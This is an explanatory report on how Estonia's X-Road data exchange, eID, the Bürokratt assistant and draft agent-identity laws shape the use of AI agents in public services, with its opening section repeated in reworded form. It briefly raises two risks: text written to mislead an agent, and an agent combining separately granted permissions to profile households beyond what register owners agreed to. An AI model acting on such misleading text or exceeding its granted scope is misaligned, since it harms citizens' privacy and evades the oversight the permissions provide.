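# AI agents in the public services of small digital states

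## What Estonia's shared data systems do, and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. A few small states that have already connected their government databases are allowing such agents in public services, or preparing to. Some agents belong to the state, while others would act for a person or company in dealings with the state. In both cases, an office has to establish what the software may do, and someone has to be accountable for its mistakes.

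Estonia has the best-documented systems and draft laws. It had 1,371,986 inhabitants in 2024, according to the Internet Society. Singapore has about six million, the United Arab Emirates around eleven million and Albania about 2.4 million. Ukraine is not small, but it has partnered with NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops X-Road, to collaborate on the software. Estonia's separate government databases use X-Road to exchange data. *Project “X-tee” or “Ristmik”*, an official history of X-Road, dates Ukraine's partnership to March 2024.

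Estonia's data exchange has been running since 2001. Its scheme for letting citizens' own AI agents deal with public offices is much newer and so far consists of a government plan, a bill and a two-year project.

### A number, a login and a portal

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code (*isikukood*), under which state registers, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records. Knowing someone's code doesn't give a stranger access to anything. It appears on invoices and class lists, which may alarm people from countries where such a number partly serves as a password. In the personal essay *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address rather than a lock.

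Each citizen's code ensures that two offices mean the same person. *Introduction of X-tee*, a plain-language guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), points out that people recognise each other by face and voice, while computers need a number to tell one Mr Smith from another (Veldre, 2016). The drawback is that a single number used everywhere makes records easy to join. Veldre describes how a requester with the right permissions can use one citizen's code to query several databases and get a joint answer.

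People prove their identity with the eID, the state-recognised means of logging in and signing documents digitally. It comes as an ID card with a chip, as Mobile-ID or as Smart-ID, each protected by cryptographic keys and PIN codes. Ilves puts the yearly total at nearly 500 million logins, about one per resident per day, and more than 100 million legally binding signatures. A private company, not the state, issues Smart-ID. National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, an entry in a catalogue of state projects, reports that the government's login service handled 27.1 million logins by Smart-ID in 2023, against 22.4 million by ID card and Mobile-ID together.

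Most people use the system through the state portal, eesti.ee. RIA's *State Portal eesti.ee* reports 7.4 million visits in 2025 by 700,000 people, about half the population. They came mostly to look at a prescription, check a sick-leave certificate or order a European health insurance card. After logging in, people can also see what the registers record about their property, vehicles and documents. Company representatives can use a service called Pääsuke to grant or withdraw the right to act for the company. The portal's data tracker shows people which public bodies have viewed their data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases and would cover about 300 if parliament approves a bill.

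### Why Estonia has no central database

When someone opens the page, the eesti.ee portal fetches the entries from the bodies that keep them. There is no single large file on each citizen, although the portal gives that impression.

Veldre traces the arrangement partly to a scandal in September 1996, when Estonian national television reported on an illegal "superdatabase" that a hacker, Imre Perli, had assembled. It let users search for people's home addresses by name and exposed the prime minister's financial obligations. Estonia has tried to avoid central databases ever since. Veldre also argues that data are power, which a democracy ought to spread out, and that keeping each fact in a single official place prevents conflicting records. When several offices keep copies of the same record, somebody updates one copy and forgets the others, and eventually nobody can tell which is right.

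Cost also favoured this approach. According to X-Road's history, in the late 1990s many different bodies kept the registers on incompatible software, and connecting them pair by pair would have taken time and money that Estonia could not spare. A pilot in 2000 joined three databases over the ordinary internet, and the national system, which left every register where it was, started on 17 December 2001. Finland later opened its own exchange on the same software, and since then Estonians have called their own installation "X-tee" and the software "X-Road".

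Separate registers can still be very large. Since 2008, a single health information system has gathered the country's medical findings, prescriptions and referrals. It answers about 5.38 million requests a day, according to a calculation from public logs in X-Road Insights' *Digilugu*. An intruder or a careless official with access to it can therefore still see a great deal of data.

### The path of one request

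Veldre's running example is a stray pet with a microchip. A municipality that finds one has to look up the owner in the Pet Register and the owner's contact details in the Population Register.

The municipality starts with the paperwork, signing a contract with RIA to become a member of X-tee. Membership lets it see in outline which services exist, but not use them. For access, it needs separate agreements with the Pet Register and the Population Register. For the Population Register, it must also show that it needs personal data to carry out a public task. It must give both registers an estimate of the daily number of requests.

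Saarmäe, Freudenthal and colleagues (2015), in *X-Road*, a technical specification, and O’Donoghue, Kivimäki and colleagues (2019), in *X-Road Security Architecture*, describe what happens after that:

1. An official logs in to the municipality's own system and enters the chip number. X-Road leaves it to the municipality to establish who the official is. The request may carry the official's identity, and the owner of a register can insist on it.
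2. The municipality's system fills in a ready-made request template and passes it to the municipality's security server, a gateway that stands between each member and the internet. The gateway looks up the Pet Register's address in a signed directory and opens an encrypted connection, on which both ends prove their identity with certificates.
3. The gateway signs the request with the municipality's key, stores a copy together with the signature, and sends the request. If the storing fails, the request goes no further.
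4. The Pet Register's gateway checks that the service exists and that its owner has allowed this particular system to use it. It then verifies the signature, stores its own copy and hands the request to the register.
5. The register answers. Its gateway attaches a digital fingerprint of the original request, signs the answer, stores a copy and sends it back.
6. The municipality's gateway checks the signature and the fingerprint, stores the answer and delivers it to the official's screen.

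If any check fails, the exchange ends with an error message. The municipality then repeats the same steps with the Population Register to reach the owner.

Data travel directly between the two bodies, without passing through RIA. RIA admits members, distributes the directory and can shut out a compromised gateway. It also receives usage statistics, and when a request looks odd, its staff can ask the sender to explain the grounds for it.

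Every X-Road request follows a template written in advance, which makes the log easy to read. Users can't send free-form questions, such as Veldre's example of a request for all the black cats on a certain street. Each log entry gives the time to the microsecond, the personal code of the person asking, the organisation on whose behalf they asked, the template and the register. Each entry depends cryptographically on those before it, and the gateways add time-stamps at intervals, so nobody can change the record without detection.

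These guarantees have limits. Veldre states that X-tee always logs requests, but O'Donoghue and colleagues note that an administrator can switch off the storing of message contents, or install a gateway with no message log at all. By default a gateway also deletes archived records after thirty days, so long-term proof depends on someone having moved them elsewhere. The larger limit is that X-Road decides on access only by organisation and by system. The municipality, and whoever reads the log afterwards, must judge whether an official had a good reason to look at the data.

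### How much traffic the system carries

X-Road Insights' *Introduction* counts 3.87 billion requests among 1,083 organisations in the 182 days from December 2025 to May 2026, or 21.27 million a day. The software company Nortal, which owns the site, analysed X-tee's public logs with the help of AI and independently of RIA. The National Capability Benchmark, citing RIA's own factsheet, gives 374.9 million requests for July 2026, or about 12 million a day, among 1,000 organisations and across 3,785 services. Neither publication explains the difference. Summer holidays and different rules for counting requests may each account for part of it. Even the lower figure is nearly nine requests a day for every person in Estonia.

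Most X-Road traffic is between public bodies. According to X-Road Insights' *Facts & Figures*, one government body queries another in 67.1% of calls, and the state supplies the data in 90.2%. Companies are the largest group of members, with 723 against 261 government bodies, but they generate only 12.9% of the traffic, and many of them are public hospitals. Private businesses querying the state account for around 4.6%. The logs can't establish whether the queries were proper, because they record that a request happened but not its legal basis or whether anyone had authorised it, according to X-Road Insights' *Methodology & limits*.

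Ilves writes that the overwhelming majority of the requests already pass from machine to machine. When a program working on a case needs an address, for example, it fetches it. Veldre mentions that a police officer writing a speeding ticket may set off a query that involves 37 databases. Software in Estonia therefore already acts without a person handling each request, and an account of what AI agents change has to start from that fact.

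### What changes when the software chooses

RIA's project page on how public services should deal with agents, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, defines an AI agent by its ability to plan steps and use other systems to complete an assigned task. The speeding-ticket program also uses other systems, but it doesn't plan. Programmers decided in advance which databases it would query and in what order, and an auditor can read those decisions in the code before the program runs. An agent gets a goal and works out the order as it goes. On X-Road it would still have to use the existing templates, so each request would be as narrow as before, but the sequence of requests would be new and unreviewed.

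An agent can also read ordinary prose. The pet-tracing program needs a chip number entered in the right field, but an agent could start from an email in which a woman explains that her cat is missing and that she moved house last month. Much of what citizens send to public offices looks like that email, so this ability is a large part of the appeal of agents. It is also a weakness, because text can mislead an agent, and some people will write text intended to do so.

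Combining permissions seems to me the hardest of these changes for the existing design to accommodate, though it gets less attention than the others.

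## What Estonia's shared data systems do, and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task. A few small states that have already connected their government databases are allowing such agents in public services, or preparing to. Some agents belong to the state, while others would act for a person or company in dealings with the state. In both cases, an office has to establish what the software may do, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes.

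Estonia has the best-documented systems and draft laws. It had 1,371,986 inhabitants in 2024, according to the non-profit Internet Society. Singapore has about six million, the United Arab Emirates around eleven million and Albania about 2.4 million. Ukraine is not small, but it has a tie to X-Road, the software through which Estonia's separate government databases exchange data. It became a partner of NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops X-Road, to collaborate on the software. *Project “X-tee” or “Ristmik”*, an official history of X-Road, dates the partnership to March 2024.

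Estonia's data exchange has been running since 2001. Its scheme for letting citizens' own agents deal with public offices is much newer and so far consists of a government plan, a bill and a two-year project.

### A number, a login and a portal

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code (*isikukood*), under which state registers, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records. A stranger gains nothing by knowing someone's code, and it appears on invoices and class lists. This may alarm people from countries where such a number partly serves as a password. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address rather than a lock.

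The code ensures that two offices mean the same person. In *Introduction of X-tee*, a plain-language guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), Veldre (2016) points out that people recognise each other by face and voice, while computers need a number to tell one Mr Smith from another. The drawback is that a single number for everything also makes records easy to join. Veldre describes how a requester can use one citizen's code to query several databases and get a combined answer.

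People prove their identity with the eID, the state-recognised means of logging in and signing documents digitally. It comes as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, each with its own cryptographic keys and PIN codes. According to Ilves, people use it each year for nearly 500 million logins, about one per resident per day, and more than 100 million legally binding signatures. National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, an entry in a catalogue of state projects, reports that the government's login service handled 27.1 million logins by the privately issued Smart-ID in 2023, compared with 22.4 million by ID card and Mobile-ID together.

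The state portal, eesti.ee, brings much of this together for the public. RIA's *State Portal eesti.ee* reports 7.4 million visits in 2025 by 700,000 people, about half the population. They came mostly to look at a prescription, check a sick-leave certificate or order a European health insurance card. After logging in, people can also see what the various registers record about their property, vehicles and documents. Company representatives can use the Pääsuke service to grant or withdraw the right to act for the company. The portal also offers the data tracker, which shows people which public bodies have viewed their data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker now covers 22 databases and would cover about 300 if parliament approves a bill.

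### Why Estonia has no central database

Each body keeps its own entries on a citizen. No single file combines them, although the portal can give that impression.

Veldre traces the arrangement partly to a scandal in September 1996, when Estonian national television reported on an illegal "superdatabase" that a hacker, Imre Perli, had assembled. The broadcast showed the prime minister's financial obligations and a search for home addresses by name. Estonia has tried to avoid central databases ever since. Veldre also gives a political reason, that data are power and a democracy ought to spread power out, and a practical one. When several offices keep copies of the same record, somebody updates one copy and forgets the others, and eventually nobody can tell which is right. Keeping each fact in only one official place prevents this.

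Cost was another reason to link the registers without moving them. According to X-Road's history, many different bodies kept the registers in the late 1990s, on incompatible software, and building new connections between them took time and money that Estonia could not spare. A pilot connected three databases in 2000, and the national system started on 17 December 2001, with every register left in place. Finland opened its own exchange on the same software in 2015, and since then "X-tee" has meant the Estonian installation and "X-Road" the software.

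Separate registers can still be very large, so an intruder or a careless official with access to one could see a great deal. Since 2008 a single health information system has gathered the country's medical findings, prescriptions and referrals. It answers about 5.38 million requests a day, according to X-Road Insights' *Digilugu*, which bases the figure on public logs.

### The path of one request

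Veldre's running example is a stray pet with a microchip. A municipality that finds one has to query the Pet Register to learn who owns the animal, then the Population Register to learn how to reach the owner.

The municipality first signs a contract with RIA to become a member of X-tee. Membership lets it see, in outline, which services exist, but does not give it access to them. For that, it needs separate agreements with the Pet Register and the Population Register. Both agreements require an estimate of the number of requests, and for the Population Register the municipality must also show that it needs personal data to carry out a public task.

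Saarmäe, Freudenthal and colleagues (2015), in *X-Road*, a technical specification, and O’Donoghue, Kivimäki and colleagues (2019), in *X-Road Security Architecture*, describe what happens after that:

1. An official logs in to the municipality's own system and enters the chip number. X-Road leaves it to the municipality to establish who the official is. The request may carry the official's identity, and the owner of a register can insist on it.
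2. The municipality's system fills in a ready-made request template and passes it to the municipality's security server, a gateway that stands between each member and the internet. The gateway looks up the Pet Register's address in a signed directory and opens an encrypted connection, on which both ends prove their identity with certificates.
3. The gateway signs the request with the municipality's key, stores a copy together with the signature, and sends the request. If the storing fails, the request goes no further.
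4. The Pet Register's gateway checks that the service exists and that its owner has allowed this particular system to use it. It then verifies the signature, stores its own copy and hands the request to the register.
5. The register answers. Its gateway attaches a digital fingerprint of the original request, signs the answer, stores a copy and sends it back.
6. The municipality's gateway checks the signature and the fingerprint, stores the answer and delivers it to the municipality's system.

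If any check fails, the exchange ends, normally with an error message. The municipality then repeats these steps with the Population Register so that it can contact the owner.

RIA admits members, distributes the directory and can shut out a compromised gateway, but the messages travel directly between the two bodies without passing through RIA. It receives usage statistics, and when a request looks odd, its staff can ask the sender to explain the grounds for it.

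The templates matter as much as the signatures. Every X-Road request must follow a template written in advance, which rules out free-form questions such as Veldre's example, a request for all the black cats on a certain street. Fixed templates also make logging much easier. A typical log entry gives the time to the microsecond, the personal code of the person asking, the organisation they were acting for, the template and the register. Each entry can also depend cryptographically on those before it, and the gateways add time-stamps at intervals, so nobody can later rewrite the record undetected.

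These guarantees have limits. Veldre states that X-tee always logs requests, but O'Donoghue and colleagues note that the software lets an administrator switch off the storing of message contents, or install a gateway with no message log at all. By default a gateway also deletes archived records after thirty days, so long-term proof depends on someone having moved them elsewhere. A larger limit is that X-Road decides on access by organisation and by system. The municipality, and whoever reads the log afterwards, must judge whether the individual official had a good reason to look.

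### How much traffic the system carries

X-Road Insights' *Introduction* counts 3.87 billion requests among 1,083 organisations in the 182 days from December 2025 to May 2026, or 21.27 million a day. The software company Nortal hosts the site, which draws on X-tee's public logs and was made with the help of AI and independently of RIA. The National Capability Benchmark, citing RIA's factsheet, gives 374.9 million requests for July 2026, or about 12 million a day, among 1,000 organisations and across 3,785 services. Neither publication explains the difference. Summer holidays and different rules for what counts as one request may each explain part of it. The lower figure still amounts to nearly nine requests a day for every person in Estonia.

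Most of this traffic is public bodies querying one another. According to X-Road Insights' *Facts & Figures*, 67.1% of calls are between government bodies, and the state supplies the data in 90.2%. Companies are the most numerous members, with 723 against 261 government bodies, but they account for only 12.9% of the traffic, and many of the members counted as companies are public hospitals. Genuinely private businesses querying the state make up around 4.6%. These figures can't establish whether the queries were proper because, according to X-Road Insights' *Methodology & limits*, the logs record that a request happened but not its legal basis or whether anyone had authorised it.

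Ilves writes that the overwhelming majority of the requests already pass from machine to machine. For example, a program fetches an address when it reaches a step in a case that requires one. Veldre mentions that a police officer writing a speeding ticket triggers the kind of query that can involve 37 related databases. Software in Estonia therefore already acts without a person making each request, and any account of what AI agents change has to start from that fact.

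### What changes when the software chooses

*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, RIA's page for a project on how public services should deal with agents, defines an AI agent by its ability to plan steps and use other systems to complete an assigned task. The speeding-ticket program also uses other systems, but it doesn't plan. Its programmers decided in advance which databases it would query, and an auditor can read those decisions in the code before the program runs. An agent is given a goal and decides the order of its steps as it works. On X-Road it would still have to use the existing templates, so each request would be as narrow as before, but the requests would follow a new sequence that nobody had reviewed.

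An agent can also read ordinary prose. The pet-tracing program needs a chip number in the right box, but an agent could start from a woman's email explaining that her cat has vanished and that she moved house last month. Much of what citizens send to public offices looks like that email, so the ability to read prose is a large part of an agent's appeal. It is also a weakness, because text can mislead an agent, and some people will write text for that purpose.

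The existing design offers the least protection against an agent combining permissions. Suppose the municipality holds one set of permissions for tracing pet owners, another for allotting school places and a third for paying benefits. The owner of each register agreed to each use separately. X-Road checks which system sent a request, so the municipality can keep the three sets apart by running a separate program for each. An agent that works across all three removes that separation. It could assemble a profile of a household that no register's owner ever agreed to, and every request would still pass because it came from a known member, with a valid signature, for a permitted service. The log would record each request accurately but not why the software made it, so an auditor would have to guess the reason.

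RIA starts by dividing an agent's work into reading information, taking actions such as submitting an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. An agent allowed to read information should not automatically be allowed to act, and an agent allowed to act may still need a person to sign. These principles seem sound, but RIA has yet to test them in a working service. The project runs until April 2028.

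### Agents of the state and agents of the citizen

A state-run agent is one that a public body operates to serve citizens or help officials. Estonia's example is Bürokratt, a virtual assistant shared by public bodies. The public body operating an agent decides what it may access, can switch it off, and is itself the party to any X-Road agreements the agent relies on.

An office has none of that control over a personal agent, which a person or company chooses to deal with the state on their behalf. The software may come from a foreign firm and change from week to week. A personal agent also cannot simply join X-Road, whose members are organisations with contracts and gateways; Veldre says explicitly that the system is not for individuals' home use. The agent has to use services meant for people. Ilves compares it with an accountant, who logs in under her own identity when she files a company's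 taxes. The tax authority's system records that she is not the owner, what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. An agent that does the same job with the owner's login leaves no such record, so offices cannot tell its actions from the owner's.

That is also bad for the owner, who has to hand over everything to delegate one chore. In June, the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) set out a plan to let people limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. A November 2026 bill, which parliament has not passed, would give an agent an identifier linked to a person, called the agent code. The person could attach to this code a mandate, a machine-readable record of who may act for whom.

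### Why small states move early, and what they lack

RIA justifies its work on agents partly by Estonia's shrinking working-age population. A small state has to staff much the same range of offices as a large one with fewer people, so software that takes over routine steps helps it more. It is difficult to establish how much more. e-Estonia's *X-road*, a promotional page, claims that the data exchange saves over 1,345 years of working time annually, but it gives no method, so the figure is weak evidence.

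Estonia's shared infrastructure already gives an office that wants to try an AI agent a login, a way to identify people and a connection to other registers. The National Capability Benchmark lists what X-Road, the country's data exchange system, needed to work: a legal mandate that binds every agency, a national identity system, and an administration "small enough" to act together. It attributes X-Road's success mainly to the law, especially the "once-only" rule, which bars agencies from asking citizens for data that another agency already holds. Finland and Iceland run the same software, so the technology can be used in other countries, but the Benchmark considers passing the law the hardest part.

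Having few layers of decision-making also helps. The prime minister's AI advisory board agreed on the agent plan at its second meeting, in June 2026, with the prime minister's backing, and a bill followed by November. That is quick for most governments, though drafting a bill is much easier than putting it into practice.

Estonia's small size also leaves gaps. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave Estonia 0.83 in its 2025 index of digital government, against an average of 0.70, but found that the lead institution could do more to develop its workforce. Estonia scored slightly below average, 0.71 against 0.75, for building digital methods into the design of public-sector processes, which agents would have to fit into. RIA's project on agents has one million euros for two years, which pays for analysis and a pilot but not for a permanent team of specialists.

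Bargaining power is even scarcer, because a country of 1.4 million people is a minor customer for any large AI company and its language is a minor concern. The Institute of the Estonian Language told the June meeting that AI models vary in quality in Estonian and that the simpler and cheaper ones often do worse, so a small public body may have to pay more for a model that writes to its citizens properly. RIA warns that without its own rules, the state could come to depend on foreign proprietary products. With X-Road, Estonia got around its small size by sharing the work with Finland. It gave Finland the source code in 2014, and the two countries later published it and set up NIIS to develop it together. Large AI models cost far more to build than software for passing messages between registers, so sharing the cost with one or two neighbours will help much less.

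## Assistants that governments run themselves

Bürokratt is the Estonian state's shared virtual assistant, a chat window on public bodies' websites where people ask questions in ordinary Estonian. So far it does little of the planning that distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program, but it is the part of Estonia's plans for state-run agents that the public can already use.

The government wanted much more from the start. OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, dates the vision paper to 24 February 2020. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, people were to use public digital services by voice, on any common device with a built-in assistant, so the state might not need to develop separate apps or websites. The state would also tell people about upcoming deadlines, or offer them services before they asked. Nearly seven years after the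 vision paper, people mostly type questions and read answers.

### How Bürokratt handles a question

Several Estonian agencies used to run their own chatbots, and people had to work out which one to ask. *Bürokratt*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes the replacement as a network in which each body has its own assistant and the assistants can pass questions to one another. In the planned design, if someone asked the Tax and Customs Board's assistant how to renew an ID card, a central classifier would identify the Police and Border Guard Board as the responsible body and send the question to its assistant. If that assistant couldn't find an answer, it would hand the user over to a human customer service agent.

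It is unclear how much of this routing already works. The OECD entry, submitted by Estonia's national contact point, states that the network automatically directs people to the appropriate source, but Apolitical lists the classifier among the parts that RIA plans to build first. RIA may be replacing an older mechanism, or the OECD entry may describe the design rather than the running service.

In the older version of these assistants, staff at each body taught the software a fixed set of questions and answers. It could answer familiar questions, but staff had to keep adding new ones. The newer version uses a large language model with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches sources the body has chosen and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. Staff no longer train it question by question, but they do have to keep the sources correct,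 since an outdated page will produce an outdated answer. The first site to switch was id.ee, RIA's help site for electronic identity. RIA reports better answers and less upkeep there, though it is judging its own software.

The move to language models also makes it harder to hand users over to a human when they need one. RIA's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Bürokratt directs people to a customer service representative if it gets stuck. An older bot is clearly stuck when a question matches nothing in its set. But a language model can misunderstand a question and still answer it fluently, so the software may not detect that a human should take over, and the user may not notice either.

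Passing conversations between public bodies is a legal problem as well as a technical one. Someone who asks the Tax and Customs Board's assistant why a sickness benefit hasn't arrived reveals something about their health. If the assistant forwards the conversation to the Health Insurance Fund, that personal data moves from one body to another. Riigikontroll's *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025), an overview by Estonia's National Audit Office, notes that a body needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as the person's consent or a need arising from a contract. Two bodies using X-Road agree in advance what a request may contain, but they can't do this for what people type into a chat window, so the law has to cover the forwarding of free text.

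Apolitical reports plans for each institution or policy area to run its own agent, which could lodge a query, file an application or make a booking for the user. The government eventually wants to connect Bürokratt to Finland's AuroraAI, so that Estonians living abroad could arrange services through it. For now, besides answering questions, Bürokratt mainly directs users to the right service or to a person.

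### Use, cost and accuracy

Adoption of Bürokratt has grown steadily. Riigikontroll, which finished its inquiries in December 2024, found ten public bodies using it. Estonia's chief data officer counted 18 organisations by October 2025, according to Apolitical, and the OECD entry lists 22 "service environments" in March 2026. One body may run more than one such environment, so the OECD figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The users include the tax, police and statistics authorities and at least one municipality, Rae Parish.

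Developing Bürokratt had cost more than six million euros by the time of the audit. Hosting it is much cheaper. According to Apolitical, each institution pays about €150 a month for hosting in the state's cloud, plus charges for using large language models. At that rate, hosting for 22 institutions would cost under €40,000 a year in total, before the extra charges. Each institution's staff also spend time gathering and tidying the material the assistant answers from, which may well cost more than the hosting.

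Much less has been published about how well Bürokratt works. The OECD entry says the team tracks how many questions receive correct answers, but it gives no percentage. It mentions positive effects in most of the 22 environments without describing or measuring them. Apolitical, whose case study is generally favourable, also finds few published results. Nobody outside the project can work out what an answered question costs, or whether the switch to language models has improved the answers, without the number of conversations, the share of correct answers and the share of conversations that a human had to finish. The OECD entry also warns that a correct answer may still leave the user dissatisfied. For example, a user may learn which form to fill in but still have to complete it themselves.

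In November 2026 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which leads the country's AI policy, rated the most widely used AI applications. It advised public bodies, companies and residents never to use three of them and put Bürokratt on a middle, yellow list. Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026) reports that Silver Traat, who heads RIA's department for AI and innovation, replied that yellow does not mean the software is insecure or banned. ChatGPT and Claude are on the same list, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026) in the Russian-language business publication Деловые ведомости. The yellow rating therefore only advises caution, but it also means that after six years of work the state's own assistant is rated no higher than these foreign products.

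### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, carries out services inside a single portal, so people can finish a task where they asked about it. Bürokratt's users, by contrast, mostly get an answer and then have to complete the task elsewhere.

Issuing an income certificate, for example, would suit such an assistant well. The state already holds the figures, the person is asking about themselves, and no official has to make a judgment. If the assistant produces a certificate for the wrong year, the user can see the mistake and ask again. Applying for a disability benefit would be different, because a misunderstood sentence could lead to a wrong application and the person might not find out for weeks. Success with certificates would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant could handle harder services.

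A single portal should also make it easier to connect a chat to a service, since nobody has to persuade twenty other bodies to join a network first. In Estonia, each body is responsible for its own assistant and sources. This fits the country's separate registers, but progress then depends on many separate decisions. Apolitical reports that the Bürokratt team has described bringing partners into the network as one of its difficulties. Estonia could adopt part of the Ukrainian approach through its own state portal.

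### How many AI projects Estonia has

Estonians call the state's AI applications *kratid*, after a creature from folklore, and for years the government kept a public list of them. The list contained more than 130 solutions from 53 public bodies, including 27 in health, the largest group. When Riigikontroll examined the list, it was two to three years out of date and included projects their owners had stopped using. Several specialists told the auditors that many of the entries weren't AI, because they followed fixed rules and could not learn from data.

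The auditors therefore made their own count. They sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries and other large public bodies and received 48 replies. Twenty had built some form of AI, and fewer than 30 solutions were in active use. Elsewhere in the same overview, the auditors write that only a few solutions are in active use, and that most are still in testing and bring no significant savings, better services or faster decisions. "Fewer than 30" is thus best read as an upper limit for the bodies that replied.

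Most of the software the auditors found is for recognition or prediction. The agricultural agency uses satellite data to check whether farmers have mown their fields. The tax authority uses models to look for fraud in VAT refund claims. A tool at the Unemployment Insurance Fund estimates a client's chance of finding work within six months and shows which circumstances affect it most. Officials act on the information from these tools, none of which plans and carries out a series of steps itself.

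Riigikontroll doesn't say how many projects have been abandoned, but it notes that public bodies no longer use or develop many of those on the list. It attributes this largely to funding. European Union grants pay most of the cost of building AI applications in Estonia but usually not the cost of maintaining them, which the state has to cover from its own budget. When a body can't find that money, nobody updates the application after delivery, so its content goes out of date and it eventually becomes useless.

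Other projects never reached development. Seven bodies blamed a lack of money and expertise, and two mentioned the sensitivity of the data. Another two cited inaccurate models and failed attempts, including cases where ordinary automation would have been cheaper. If a task always follows the same rules, a conventional program will usually be cheaper than a language model and easier to check.

Among the 20 bodies that had built something, 80% named poor data as an obstacle, 65% funding, 60% a shortage of technical knowledge and 50% legal restrictions. Across all 48 bodies, only one called its data good, and a third were doing nothing to assess or improve their data. This is surprising in a country known for its registers. X-Road can deliver a record reliably and prove who sent it, but it can't ensure that the record is correct or complete. The auditors give the example of the health information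 system, where doctors have entered much of the patient information as free text, which is difficult for machines to analyse.

Language models have since weakened part of this finding. They read free text well, so a doctor's unstructured note is a smaller obstacle for them than it was for the statistical models of 2024. But they can't supply a diagnosis that nobody recorded or determine which of two conflicting addresses is current.

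Quality control was mostly informal. Eighteen of the bodies relied on user feedback and 17 had a person check the results, while six used independent testing and four held regular audits. Officials had also begun to use commercial products. Of the 48 bodies, 41 used some ready-made foreign AI tool and 35 used ChatGPT or had done so, yet 33 had no internal rules for such tools. A count of official projects would therefore have missed much of the AI that civil servants were using, and would probably miss more today.

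The overview was also Estonia's contribution to a joint inquiry by twelve national audit offices. The resulting report, the State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), compares how well prepared the twelve countries are. The late 2024 figures remain the most careful count of AI projects in Estonia. The clearest sign of change since then is the growth of Bürokratt from ten bodies to 22 service environments.

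### The Eesti.ai programme

Eight months after the audit, the government launched Eesti.ai, a much more ambitious programme that covers the whole economy, including public services. Emerging Europe's *The Baltic vanguard* gives the launch date as 27 January 2026 and the motive as a shrinking workforce and an ageing population. Invest Estonia's *Estonia launches bold AI initiative to double productivity* (2026), an announcement from the national investment agency, gives the targets as doubling the value of Estonians' work by 2035 and raising GDP by 25% within five years and by 50% by 2035. These targets are hard to reconcile and are better understood as ambitions than as forecasts. If output per hour doubled and GDP rose by only 50%, Estonians would be working a quarter fewer hours in total.

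The advisory council that agreed the plan for agent identities in June meets four times a year with the prime minister present. Its chair is Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt. Kirke Maar leads the team that coordinates the work in the State Chancellery, the office that supports the government. The programme is meant to concentrate on a few large projects, which could help with the scattered efforts that the auditors described. Its initial funding was to come from existing support schemes and EU funds. Unless the later budget includes upkeep, the new projects could have the same trouble as the old ones.

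So far the most visible activity has been training. Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* reports that about 1,200 people took part in a pilot between April and June 2026. The State Chancellery then sought a company to build an Eesti.ai training platform, in a procurement worth ten million euros. According to Daily Baltic's *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal* (2026), the education ministry objected, asking why the state could not extend its existing platforms, including an academy that teaches digital skills to public employees, and requesting any analysis behind the decision. The procurement is worth more than the state had spent on Bürokratt by the time of the audit, so it seems reasonable to ask for that analysis before the state signs a contract.

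### Automation in the drafting rules

Many public services are hard to automate because of how the law is worded. Software can easily check a benefit claim that depends on a registered address, but not one that depends on whether two people "run a household together". Engineers usually discover this after parliament has passed the law.

*Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes an amendment that the Estonian government proposed in early 2026 to HÕNTE, the rules ministries follow when they prepare legislation. Before a ministry drafts a law, it analyses the problem and the possible solutions. The amendment would require this analysis to consider whether automation or AI could be part of the solution. If the law required a new IT system, the explanatory memorandum would have to discuss the use of AI in it. Ministries would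 also have to assess a law's "impact on digital society", alongside its social, economic and environmental impact. The amendment was open for public consultation in March, and the government planned for it to take effect on 1 May 2026.

The duty is only to consider the question, and a ministry may answer no. Lehtmets sees this as the strength of the method, because civil servants follow procedural rules in their daily work but can easily ignore a strategy document. The weakness is that the amendment deliberately doesn't specify how to carry out the analysis, on the grounds that the technology changes too quickly. The government concedes in its memorandum that the duty will add to officials' workload and that its practical effect is hard to predict. A busy official with no method to follow could comply by pasting in a paragraph. The government has promised guidance and training, whose quality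 will probably matter more than the rule itself.

### A tool that looks for mistakes in bills

AI might also help governments catch errors in the text of laws, such as an expensive one in Estonia. Parliament amended the gambling tax, intending to raise it on all remote gambling, but the new wording mentioned games of skill and left out games of chance. Online casinos would therefore pay no tax in 2026. modparl's *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the loss at about two million euros a month. Over a year, that is roughly the 28 million dollars in the headline of Wired's 2026 report, which AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia’s AI ‘Fuckup Finder’* repeats.

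Luukas Ilves, the former government chief information officer, asked two AI models, Claude and Gemini, to check the amendment against the existing law for inconsistencies. Both found the mistake immediately. The next day he built Apsakaleidja, a tool that runs every draft bill before parliament through an AI model and reports missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended consequences. Ilves is not a programmer, but with an AI coding service it took him three or four hours. He could do this because the Estonian parliament publishes its bills in machine-readable form. The prime minister shared the tool within two hours of its release, and officials told Ilves that they had already used it to find and correct errors in their own bills.

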